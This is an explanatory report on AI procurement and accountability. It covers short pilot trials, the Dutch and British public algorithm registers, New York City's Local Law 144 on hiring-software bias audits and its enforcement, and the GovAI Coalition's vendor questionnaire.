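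In November 2024 federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder, Joanna Smith-Griffin, with securities fraud, wire fraud and aggravated identity theft. They allege that she defrauded investors of nearly $10 million (Fittes, 2024, *AllHere Founder Faked Financial Consultant Emails, Defrauded Investors, Federal Prosecutors Allege*). Smith-Griffin has pleaded not guilty. The charges concern what she told investors, not how well the chatbot worked. If the allegations are true, investors with millions of dollars at stake also failed to see through the company's claims, so it would be unreasonable to expect a small district to do better.

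The case appears to be unresolved. Law360's case page, *USA v. Smith-Grffin* (2024), lists an April 2025 report that the founder was in talks with prosecutors to resolve it. The court has repeatedly postponed hearings, and in September 2025 the prosecutor asked for more time to discuss a "potential disposition", which could mean a plea agreement.

In February 2026, as part of a related federal investigation, the FBI searched the home and office of the district's superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, who resigned in June. Carvalho denies wrongdoing, and prosecutors had not charged him when he resigned, according to Blume (2026), in *Carvalho Resigns as L.A. Unified Superintendent Amid Federal Investigation*.

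### What a short pilot can catch

Some educators argue that a buyer does not need large samples, because a short trial and a few calls to other customers will expose the worst products. The arithmetic partly supports them. The rule of three also works in reverse: to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, a tester needs about three divided by the error rate. For the example clinic, which produces 100 notes a day, this gives:

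| True rate of severe errors | Notes needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Time for one clinic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 60 | less than a day |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 3 working days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30 working days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | about 16 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 13.6 years |

A clinic that checks every note for a week will almost certainly notice if one in 50 contains a severe error, and it can reject that product without a statistician's help. It is unlikely to notice a rate of one in 10,000, even though that is ten times the advertised limit and would mean 1,980 severe errors a year across the 900 clinics.

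Sumner County's pilot in Tennessee shows how a school district can use a short trial well. The district started with a problem, flat reading scores in its middle schools, and looked for a tool to address it. Its superintendent, Scott Langford, told Sequeira that most products on the market "don't really do much" to change anything for students. Five days in one classroom could show whether the tool ran reliably, whether pupils used it and whether the teacher found its feedback sensible. If 25 pupils each used it once a day, the district would see 125 uses, enough for a 95% chance of encountering any given fault that affected at least one use in 42. This assumes each use is independent, and repeated use by the same pupils would probably reveal somewhat less.

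The second stage could have tested whether the tool improved reading, because Sumner put it in half of its sixth-grade classrooms and left the other half for comparison. Assigning the classrooms at random and comparing reading scores would have made this a small controlled trial. Sequeira's account includes no such comparison, so the district's decision to keep the tool shows that staff were satisfied, which is weaker evidence than a gain in reading.

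Pilots can also reveal problems that don't show up in a vendor's average. Sequeira reports that a middle school teacher piloting an AI tool noticed it penalising or misreading English learners, and that the students had noticed the bias too. LAist's *California’s two biggest school districts botched AI deals* reports that a San Diego teacher found through ordinary use that a grading tool saved time but sometimes gave the wrong grade. Both teachers could compare the output with work they knew. But a doctor who reads a fluent note hours after the consultation may not remember that the patient mentioned an allergy, and so may not notice that it is missing.

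References from other customers are most useful for things those customers easily notice, such as whether the vendor delivered, whether the product crashed and whether anyone answered the phone. They are much less useful for rare errors. If ten clinics report that they have never seen a severe error, the buyer needs to know how many notes each one compared with a recording, which may be none. The vendor also usually chooses which customers a buyer can call, and is unlikely to include unhappy ones.

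A buyer can also ask the vendor to explain its claims in plain English. Stephen Aguilar, a researcher at the University of Southern California and a former developer of education software, told the news outlet CalMatters that a vendor that cannot do this may be overselling its product or hiding behind jargon. He also warned that different versions of a model can give different results, so a school needs to evaluate a tool more than once.

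## How complete are public registers of government AI?

Public registers are meant to list where government AI products are in use, so that an official, a journalist or a resident can look this up in one place. A regulator cannot learn from a buyer's own trial where else the product is in use.

The Netherlands and the United Kingdom each have a national register. The Dutch Algorithm Register is voluntary and open to every level of government. The British register holds records that follow the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which is mandatory for central government and optional for councils. Both registers are for public bodies, so even a complete register would leave out private clinics and small firms.

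### What an entry contains

An ATRS record describes one tool. The organisation using it fills in a template, and the government publishes the completed template on its website, GOV.UK. Under the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024), a record should focus on what the organisation uses the tool for and what it did to make sure the tool was suitable. A regulator can use this information to judge how urgent a fault is.

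Some of the other fields are narrower:

- The phase field shows whether the tool is in a pilot, in full use or retired. An organisation that stops using a tool is supposed to send in an updated record.
- "Dataset purposes" shows which data the developers used for training and which for testing. A careful reader can learn from it whether the developers set data aside for a test, though not how well the tool did.
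- The date of publication gives a rough idea of how old the description may be.
- "ATRS version", which the *Algorithmic transparency records* repository displays with each entry, is easy to misread. It refers to the edition of the template, not the release of the product.

How much a reader learns about the vendor's product depends on the organisation. The policy tells public bodies to warn vendors, in the invitation to tender, that they will have to accept this degree of openness. It also cautions that broad use of the exemption for commercial secrets would defeat the purpose. But it allows flexibility on technical detail and accepts a broad summary of how the tool works where a detail is sensitive. A regulator searching for every user of a particular release of a product could therefore find one organisation's record precise enough and another's too vague.

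According to *Netherlands*, a survey of the Dutch law on automated decisions (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026), Dutch register entries include a risk category and show whether the organisation has carried out an impact assessment, for example on privacy or human rights. An impact assessment examines what could go wrong but doesn't measure how often the tool is wrong, so readers have to look elsewhere for test results.

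### Does an AI note-taker need a record?

The British policy requires a record for a tool that significantly influences a decision affecting the public or that interacts directly with the public. The requirement also covers pilots, so it should capture some trials that don't appear in ordinary purchasing records.

The policy's examples of uses that need no record include a civil servant occasionally using Microsoft Copilot to transcribe and summarise internal meetings. Note-taking was prominent among the AI uses that Worthy and colleagues found in London's adult social care, so a council that followed this example literally would leave one of its most common uses of AI out of the repository.

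By contrast, a tool that summarises public submissions does need a record if officials make decisions from the summary. Software that turns handwriting into text needs no record when a department uses it to archive old documents, but it does when the department uses it to read application forms, because a misread form could deprive someone of a service. A note-taker that drafts a social worker's assessment of a resident seems much closer to the software reading application forms. A council that thinks of the note-taker as office software could still decide that it needs no record, and because the policy doesn't bind councils, nobody has to settle the question.

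### How many Dutch bodies have published anything?

The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 513 affiliated organisations and 1,450 published descriptions on June 5, 2026. The number of affiliated organisations overstates participation because "affiliated" means having an account, as the interior ministry explained in a December 2025 letter to parliament (*Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). At that time, 300 of the 500 organisations with accounts had published something.

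The dashboard also gives a figure of 342 municipalities, which is simply the number of municipalities in the country. Its list shows what each has done, and similar lists cover other types of public body:

| Type of body | Total | Has published | Account only | No account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Municipalities | 342 | 195 | 89 | 58 |
| Provinces | 12 | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Environmental services | 28 | 15 | 6 | 7 |
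| Safety regions | 25 | 6 | 4 | 15 |
| Regional health services | 25 | 2 | 1 | 22 |

The dashboard shows at least one entry for 194 municipalities, or 57%. This excludes Drimmelen, which is marked as having published but has no current descriptions. The regional health services, which are public health bodies and not doctors' practices, have barely started publishing. The dashboard has no category for schools or general practices.

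About 900 of the 1,450 descriptions come from municipalities, including 185 from the four largest cities. About three-quarters of the municipalities with entries have five or fewer. These numbers are unlikely to reflect actual use. Amsterdam lists 69 algorithms and Maastricht lists none. Asten, a small municipality in the south, lists 13, more than twice as many as the city of Eindhoven. The differences probably depend on how thoroughly each municipality searched and what it considered worth listing.

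The figure of 1,450 is a count of algorithm descriptions, not AI products. The register includes simple algorithms that follow fixed rules, and it can contain 50 descriptions of the same product if 50 municipalities each describe it. In June, 41 descriptions were categorised as high-risk AI systems, 653 as "impactful algorithms" and 757, just over half, as "other algorithms".

The register is still growing, but more slowly. It gained an average of 54 descriptions a month between July and December 2025, and 25 a month between January and May 2026. Ministries had promised to register their high-risk systems by the end of 2025, so that deadline may partly explain the slowdown. The organisations willing to register may also have already listed most of the systems they know about.

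### Why the Dutch register is still voluntary

No Dutch law requires public bodies to register their algorithms, but in 2023 the government promised parliament that the register would be up to date in 2025 and include at least the high-risk algorithms, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Minister en de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2025). Members of parliament were dissatisfied with progress and passed several motions, including one that asked every ministry for a plan to register its impactful algorithms too.

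Parliament also asked whether a legal duty to register would make sense. The state secretary answered on September 9, 2025, in an earlier *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), that it was not (yet) time for one. Officials who had explored the idea expected a law to slow things down, take a lot of time and money, and require a costly system of supervision. Verboeket and van den Brink write that registration will become compulsory at a later stage, but the state secretary's letter contains no commitment to that and no date.

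The state secretary proposed relying on audits. The government already has an Algorithm Framework, a guide to the rules and good practice for public bodies that use algorithms. It wants to turn this into a standard that independent IT auditors can check compliance with. The board of a municipality, for instance, would then have to answer to the elected council for the auditor's findings, and national regulators could build on that. In the letter, the state secretary also asked the government's internal audit service to test the quality and completeness of the existing entries. The results would be the best evidence of how complete the register is, but they do not appear to be public yet.

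Audits can help complete a register only if organisations have the staff to write the missing entries. In June 2025 the register contained nothing from any organisation under the climate ministry, according to the Ministerie van Klimaat en Groene Groei's *Brief van de Minister van Klimaat en Groene Groei* (2025). The ministry pointed out that registration takes knowledge and time from scarce IT staff, who also have to modernise old systems. A municipality with a handful of IT staff will probably find registration harder than a national ministry does.

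### The British standard before and after it became compulsory

The UK introduced the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) in November 2021 and made it compulsory for central government departments in February 2024. Few bodies had used it voluntarily. Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 published records in May 2025, 53 of them added in the previous 12 months, which leaves six from the first two and a half years. By April 2026 there were 125, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the standard's history.

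The duty covers departments and the arm's-length bodies (public agencies that work at some distance from ministers) that serve or deal with the public. Government Digital Service's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub* describes the standard as only "recommended" for the broader public sector. *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* encourages these organisations to complete a record for each tool that meets the criteria. Councils, schools and general practices can therefore ignore the standard without breaking any rule.

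Even central government's records are complete only within limits. The Government Digital Service, which runs the standard, reports that by the end of 2025 departments had published records for all in-scope tools they had identified as of March 2025. It says this gives "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. But the records leave out any tool that a department had overlooked, judged out of scope or adopted after March. They also leave out arm's-length bodies, which run many of the services people use.

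The two countries' totals do not show which register is more complete, because the Dutch one accepts simple algorithms with little effect on anyone, while the British duty is limited to tools that influence decisions or deal with the public. But the comparison is some evidence that a register can be filled without a law. British bodies produced about six voluntary records in two and a half years, while Dutch ones produced more than a thousand under repeated pressure from parliament. The Dutch dashboard also names every municipality that has published nothing, which local journalists and councillors can use.

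### What outside searches found

To judge how complete a register is, someone has to find AI systems by other means and check how many are registered. Dutch auditors came closest to doing this in 2024. They found 433 AI systems that national government bodies were using or had tested, and only 5% of them (about 22) were in the Dutch register, according to DutchNews' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024).

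The count of 433 systems covered 70 national departments and agencies but no municipalities. It included 167 experiments, which organisations may see little point in registering, and only 120 systems in regular use. Even if all 22 or so registered systems were among those 120, the register would have covered about 18% of them. Many of the systems processed information or improved internal work without directly affecting citizens, so leaving them off the register is less serious than leaving off a system that looks for benefit fraud.

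The count of 433 could also be too low, because it includes only systems that organisations reported to the auditors. The risk categories also depend partly on an organisation's own judgement. Ewout Irrgang of the audit office told the broadcaster NOS that "there is a drive not to classify AI systems as risky", because those not classified as risky avoid the stricter EU rules.

The 5% figure is more than two years old. The register has grown a great deal since then, but the government's use of AI has presumably grown too. Nobody can update the percentage without a new count of the systems in use.

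Municipalities have no equivalent of the 433. Verboeket and van den Brink cite three research scans of Dutch public bodies, which had examined 74 AI applications by 2019, 165 by 2021 and 266 by 2024. Municipalities accounted for 39% of the 266, or about 104. The register now holds almost nine times as many municipal descriptions, because it includes ordinary algorithms and because the scans never attempted a full count. Outside searches are also incomplete, so an incomplete register can still contain far more than a researcher could find alone.

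The same 2024 scan found that half of the AI applications used by municipalities were anonymisation tools or software bought from a private company. National bodies had developed most of their systems themselves. A register of national systems therefore mainly lists systems the government built, so a municipal register would be more useful for tracing a vendor's customers.

In the July 2026 mapping by Worthy and colleagues, four of the 32 London boroughs (12.5%) have ATRS records. This percentage doesn't show what share of tools is recorded, because a borough with one record and ten unrecorded tools counts as taking part, while one with no tool in scope counts as missing. The mapping's table of uses also treats each use alike, although some are much larger than others. Hillingdon's chatbot, for example, handles 40% of the borough's contact with residents.

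The researchers found local media stories about AI in 16 London boroughs, more than the ATRS repository covered, though a news story is unlikely to include the technical details found in a good record. Eleven boroughs had published a strategy or similar document. Eight had received a total of 61 freedom of information requests about AI, and eight had mentioned it in council or committee meetings. Four had an oversight board, and three more were setting one up.

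Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, tested whether municipalities could describe their own use of algorithms. *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in municipalities* reports that the group sent freedom of information requests to the country's ten largest municipalities. Only Nijmegen provided the documents within the four-week legal limit, and Amsterdam, Utrecht and Groningen provided documents late. The group concluded that the municipalities' inventories were in poor shape.

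The study didn't count unregistered systems, and it covered ten of 342 municipalities. These were the ten most likely to employ specialists, so smaller ones may well be worse organised. But a municipality's late reply is weak evidence that its register is incomplete. Nijmegen answered on time and listed four algorithms in June 2026, while Amsterdam answered late and listed 69. A municipality with more algorithms has more documents to find, and it can be bad at answering requests but fairly good at publishing on its own initiative.

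### The case for registers

The official argument for registers is that they allow public scrutiny, since people affected by a decision should be able to find out that an algorithm helped to make it. The Dutch register followed a scandal over childcare benefits, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of people of fraud after algorithms had helped to pick out suspects. The victims could not challenge the algorithms because they didn't know about them.

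Compiling a register may also be useful in itself, because an institution has to find out what it uses before it can publish a list. The climate ministry planned to ask again in November 2025 which of its systems contained an algorithm, as part of its work on the register. In July 2025 the Government Digital Service began offering British public bodies sessions to help them map their tools and write records. The poor inventories that Bits of Freedom found suggest that many institutions need this kind of prompting.

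*Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, a page that the government's former Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) wrote for councils, argues that the standard's template prompts staff to ask better questions when they build or buy a tool. That is plausible, since a buyer who has to publish what data a product uses will need to ask the vendor. The template would help most if staff filled it in before signing the contract, because the vendor has less reason to answer afterwards.

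### The case against them

Critics object that registers are selective, and the exemptions partly support this. According to a letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, organisations may withhold some algorithms that select people for fraud checks, or leave out their risk indicators, because a fraudster who knew what triggers a check could avoid it. This concern is reasonable, but it means that the systems most like those in the benefits scandal are among the easiest for an organisation to justify leaving out.

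A partial entry answers much of this objection, because an organisation can disclose that the system exists, what it is for and who is responsible for it without publishing the indicators. The Dutch government expects organisations to be able to justify withholding an algorithm. The British government considers it unusual for even a tool's existence to have to stay secret. It tells organisations to mark a withheld field as exempt and give a general reason, so readers can at least see that something is missing.

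Registers also omit AI that institutions don't know they use, and this gap is harder to fix. A council can't register free AI accounts or AI features added to existing software if nobody there has noticed them. Bits of Freedom wants a legal duty to register high-impact algorithms, which would probably bring in many systems that councils know about but haven't listed. Councils would still have to find the others before they could register them.

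Entries also go out of date when vendors change their products, and the staff who wrote the entries may have left. The British rule on retired tools helps with one kind of outdated entry, provided someone remembers to send the update. An old entry still shows that an institution once used the product, and a regulator can call to ask whether it still does, so critics who conclude that a stale register is worse than none go too far. The main danger is assuming that an institution with no entry doesn't use the product.

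### Who reads the entries?

Ordinary residents seldom seem to look for this information. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a study for the British government as it developed its algorithmic transparency standard, found that participants wanted the information to be available, most likely on a website, but that few members of the public would know to look for it. BritainThinks called algorithmic transparency "a very low engagement topic" and expected publication alone to have little effect on public knowledge or trust. The Open Government Partnership, an international body, also notes that the public may not seek the information.

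This research looked at what people thought they would do, not at visits to a working register. The Government Digital Service reports that it has since analysed published records, in March 2026, to find out how well they increase public understanding and trust. It says the work gave it insights for future reporting, but it has not said whether trust rose or fell, and no full evaluation appears to be public. Analysing the records could show whether they are clear, but measuring trust would also require asking people who had read them.

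Supporters reply that a register needs only a few expert readers. Participants in the BritainThinks research expected journalists and researchers to examine the records on their behalf and raise any concerns. Worthy and colleagues did this when they checked the boroughs against the ATRS repository, and the Dutch interior ministry says its register increasingly serves public bodies, regulators and researchers as well as residents. There is less evidence that this scrutiny has led to results, such as the withdrawal of a harmful system because someone found it in a register.

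Experts can examine only what a register contains, and they would find nothing for most of the institutions in London. BritainThinks suggested informing the people affected more directly, through signs, letters or local announcements. For example, patients could be told in an appointment letter that software will draft the doctor's notes, so they would know before the consultation even if they had never heard of a register.

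## Did New York City's disclosure law reveal which employers use hiring software?

The Dutch and British registers leave out private companies. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to disclose their use of software that scores or screens job applicants. Each employer publishes on its own website, and the city keeps no central collection. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found audits posted by only 31 organisations, some of them vendors, in a search that lasted more than a year. Nobody knows how many other employers use such software.

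### What employers have to do

*Int. No. 1894-A*, the New York City Council bill that became the law, covers tools that use machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a "simplified output", such as a score. The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgement in hiring or promotion. The law applies to jobs based at least partly in a New York City office, including remote jobs attached to one.

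The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Its guide for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), sets out three duties:

- Bias audit: within the past year, an independent auditor must have compared how the tool selects or scores people of different sexes, races and combinations of the two.
- Posted summary: the employer must publish the main results, the source of the data and the date it began using the tool.
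- Notice: at least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city. It can do so in the job posting, by mail or email, or in a general notice on its careers page.

The law covers early screening, so it can apply to a tool that only sorts applications. It doesn't apply when a recruiter uses software to search for people who have not applied.

The penalty is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) calculates a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year ($1,500 a day for 365 days). It also points out that the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per system, job posting or applicant, so an employer can't easily work out what a breach would cost.

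The law lets an employer keep using a tool whatever the audit finds, although other laws still prohibit discrimination. Vendors have no duties under the law, but they may commission audits for their customers to use. The department's required contents for an audit summary don't include the product's name or version. A regulator looking for the users of a faulty product could therefore read a complete summary and still not know whether it covered that product.

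### An impact ratio in numbers

The main result in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. Suppose 200 men and 150 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 80 of the men and 51 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 34%, so the impact ratio for women is

34% ÷ 40% = 0.85.

The ratio for men, the most selected group, is 1. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb and doesn't determine whether an employer has discriminated. If the tool had advanced 47 women instead of 51, the ratio for women would have been 0.78.

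For a tool that gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a disparity that matters to applicants. If an employer interviews only the top tenth, men and women could score above the median equally often but get interviews at very different rates.

### Who decides whether the law applies?

Under the department's rules, a tool substantially assists or replaces a person's judgement if the employer does any of the following:

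- relies on the tool's output alone;
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion;
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached from other factors, including a person's judgement.

Suppose two firms buy the same scoring product. The first gives the score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and experience and a written test 30% each. The law covers this firm. The second gives the written test 40%, and the score and experience 30% each, so it is exempt as long as it never lets the score overrule the other factors. An applicant to both firms can't see this difference, and the city can't see it from their websites.

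Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its hiring software, and Wright and colleagues found no formal way for anyone to challenge that decision. The rules cover a score that carries the most weight, even when a person makes the final decision. But the journalist Hilke Schellmann told Columbia News Service, in *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024), that a company can avoid the law by claiming some human involvement in hiring. Some employers seem to share this looser reading. Wright and colleagues found companies telling applicants that they did not rely solely on such tools, which is not enough for an exemption.

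A job seeker who finds no notice therefore can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has an exempt one, lawfully sent its notices by email, or is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can confirm that an employer has complied but not that it hasn't. They suggest, among other explanations, that an employer with no disclosure may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an unfavourable audit that it prefers not to publish.

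### A search of 391 employers

Wright and colleagues made the first systematic count about four months after enforcement began. They trained 155 Cornell University students to search company websites, LinkedIn and the job site Indeed as job seekers would, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask about anything missed.

| Employers searched | Number | Published an audit report | Published a notice |
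|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| With no jobs open there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent to applicants. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships, so it poorly represents restaurants, shops and other small employers.

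Of the 267 employers with jobs in the city, 14 (5%) had posted an audit report. The compliance rate is unclear because the number of employers using a tool covered by the law is unknown. The share that met the duty to publish an audit would be 100% if only those 14 had a covered tool, but about 10% if half of the 267 did. Employers' replies did little to narrow this range. Of the 26 that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

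Even trained students struggled to find the published documents. When they thought they had found an audit report, they were right only 31% of the time, because careers pages also contain privacy notices, diversity statements and pay audits. An applicant with several applications to finish would probably give up sooner.

The published results were mostly favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But employers with worse results have a reason to keep them private, since an applicant could use them in a discrimination lawsuit. In a companion study, several auditors said some clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also learned of one employer that had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. They could not establish why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool in New York.

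### What the published audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They searched employers' and auditors' websites and compared their list with those of other researchers. When an audit led them to an auditor's website, they often found several more there. The six researchers spent hundreds of hours finding the documents and converting them into a single dataset. It contains 44 reports covering 116 audits, because one report can cover several tools or jobs.

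Of the audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the nine low ratios that Wright and colleagues found, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and counts here if even one is low. All of the low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex.

Missing information made even these results hard to interpret. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered those with complete data. Suppose that in the earlier example another 50 people applied without stating their sex, and all were women. If the tool rejected all 50, the women's selection rate would be 51 out of 200, or 25.5%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.85 to 0.64. If it advanced all 50, the ratio would rise to 1.26. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such ranges with the other groups' rates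 held fixed, and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8.

They acknowledge that this is an extreme case, because the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to a single group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the share fell to 28%. It isn't possible to tell from the published figures which assumption is closer to the truth.

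The researchers found other problems with the evidence:

- Test data: 16% of the reports used test data instead of records of real applicants. Some auditors had made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, which says nothing about how the tool treats real people.
- Pooled data: the rules let an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, seemed to share some of the same results. A reader often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.
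- Dates: the researchers could not find the date of first use in 86% of the audits, although the law requires it.
- Arithmetic: 54% of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1. This can't happen if the auditor divides by the rate of the most selected group, as the rules require.

Employers also removed or replaced their reports. Some posted a new audit at the old one's web address, so the earlier results disappeared unless someone had saved a copy. The researchers found an updated 2024 report for 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other 12 employers may have stopped using the tool or kept using it without publishing.

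### How the city enforced the law

The department did not consider itself well equipped to enforce the law. Its commissioner at the time told the City Council in June 2025 that it had no expertise in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to develop it (*Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga, 2025). She said the department had received few complaints and would continue its "education-first approach".

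The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the law's first two years of enforcement and published report 2024-N-6 in December 2025. Timko and Schmidt describe the report in detail in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm, DCI Consulting Group, sells bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so it stands to gain from stricter enforcement. Two law firms' summaries agree with Timko and Schmidt on the main findings.

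The department relied mainly on complaints and received only two about hiring tools in the period, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog* (2026). The number may be low partly because complaints didn't reach the department. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's information line, 75% never got through to the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The 311 service told one caller to complain to the employer supposedly breaking the law.

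Better call handling would help only people who already suspect a breach. The department's guide says a complaint should include the name and type of the tool, but employers don't have to name it in the notice they send to candidates. An applicant who received no notice will usually know only that the employer rejected them.

The department reviewed 32 companies without waiting for complaints and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Nobody has established that all 17 were actual violations, but the gap suggests that the department's checks were superficial. The department had not used its own formal review procedure or consulted the city's technology office.

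The choice of companies limited the review even more. The department took the 32 names from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, where the lead researcher of *Auditing the Audits* works. All 32 had published an audit, so the department could find faults in those documents but couldn't identify employers that hadn't published one.

The city replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It agreed to adopt 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better complaint tracking and closer review of audits. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about. The lack of evidence is not very reassuring, since the city had looked mostly at employers that came forward and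 at complaints, which often did not reach it.

The department has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm expects tougher enforcement and advises companies to list their hiring tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws.

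Employers' duties appear unchanged. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, an August review of the law by Cunningham and Witt (2026), still lists an annual audit, a posted summary and a notice. A bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office and an online complaint portal inside the department, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 919* (2026). A portal could stop complaints from going to the wrong agency, but the office would still depend largely on people who know that an employer used AI.

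### Objections from employers and vendors

Employers face practical difficulties with the audit. Many don't record applicants' race and sex, according to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, and the city doesn't allow auditors to infer them. Most employers also lease their tools, so neither they nor their auditors normally have access to the vendor's training data or the software's inner workings.

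Even with perfect records, a small employer would struggle to measure bias reliably. If ten men and ten women apply and the tool advances five men and four women, the impact ratio for women is 0.8. Advancing one fewer woman would lower the ratio to 0.6, and advancing one more would raise it to 1. Pooling data from many employers helps, as it would for the 900 clinics, but in both cases the average can hide one institution with much worse results.

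Employers also have reason to worry about lawsuits. Publishing a poor ratio gives potential plaintiffs evidence, while an employer that publishes nothing risks a fine that the city has rarely tried to impose. Legal protection for employers that publish would reduce the incentive to hide bad results, but protection that is too broad could shield employers that knew about a disparity and did nothing.

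Business groups also object to the cost and reach of AI rules. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) argued for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that broad definitions could cover routine software and burden small businesses. The testimony concerned newer city bills, not Local Law 144, whose definition is too narrow and excludes many employers. A definition can be precise without depending on how much weight each employer gives a score. Wright and colleagues suggest covering any system that produces a score or ranking from job seekers' data, which would exclude most office software but include both firms in the earlier example.

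Columbia News Service found that some employers have avoided the tools because of the law, even though the city was not enforcing it. One company told Wright and colleagues that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Supporters could count this as a success if the tools were biased. It is hard to know whether applicants are better off, because employers don't have to publish the same figures for the people who replace the software.

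### Duties on users nobody has listed

The city can't calculate a compliance rate because it doesn't know how many employers have a covered tool. Employers also have less incentive to comply, because one that has a covered tool and publishes nothing looks the same as one that has no such tool. An employer that does publish gives the city a document to check for mistakes.

Both research teams recommend a central repository of audits, which would save searchers hundreds of hours and prevent employers from quietly replacing old results. But a missing entry would still have several possible explanations, as it does in councils' voluntary records.

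Requiring every employer above a certain size to file an answer, even if the answer is "none", would remove much of this ambiguity. In June 2026, New York's state legislature passed a related bill that would require businesses with more than 50 employees to report to the state each year on AI's impact on their hiring and business practices, according to The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026). The state could compare the reports with its payroll records and contact the firms that had not filed. But most businesses are too small for the bill to cover, and a manager who doesn't know that the company's recruitment software contains AI could report "none" in good faith.

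Connecticut will require employers to tell applicants more than New York does. Cunningham and Witt report that from October 2027, employers there will have to include the tool's trade name in their notices. An applicant could then complain about a specific product, and someone who collected enough notices could start to identify which employers use it. But the notices go to applicants and employees, so no authority would automatically receive a list. Vendors could identify most employers that use these tools from their billing records, but New York's Local Law 144 doesn't require vendors to report anything.

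## Can shared questionnaires and contracts make vendors answerable?

An institution can write duties into a vendor's contract even where no law imposes them. Small institutions seldom have a lawyer to draft such terms or enough business to persuade a vendor to accept them, so some American public bodies have pooled the work. The GovAI Coalition, a network of government agencies, has written a questionnaire and contract clauses for AI products. The Student Data Privacy Consortium has a standard privacy agreement that one school district signs with a vendor and other districts then adopt.

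Vendors have so far provided few test results in response to the coalition's questionnaire. The school agreement has helped regulators more, because districts file their signed copies in a searchable registry that shows who has an agreement for which product.

### How the GovAI Coalition began

In 2023, staff of the City of San José asked companies about privacy and data use in their products, and the companies were reluctant to answer. *Government AI Coalition*, a short history by the GovAI Coalition, reports that officials elsewhere had the same trouble and that about 50 agencies joined a first meeting that November. *How Cities Use the Power of Public Procurement for Responsible AI* (Polsky and Doty, 2024) describes an agency that was comparing bids for translation software when one vendor refused to disclose its accuracy figure, calling it proprietary.

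The GovAI Coalition published its first templates in March 2024. By August 2025 it had more than 850 member agencies, according to its slides (GovAI Coalition, 2025), and it has since passed 900. Government Technology reports that San José's council voted unanimously to make it an independent nonprofit. Vendors can join the coalition but can't sit on its procurement committee.

### What the FactSheet covers

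The AI FactSheet is a form that a vendor fills in about one product. After the names of the vendor and the system, the GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* has these questions:

| Heading | What the vendor has to explain |
|---|---|
| Overview | What the system is, in brief |
| Purpose | What each function does and why, with any options and default settings |
| Intended domain | The field the system is meant for |
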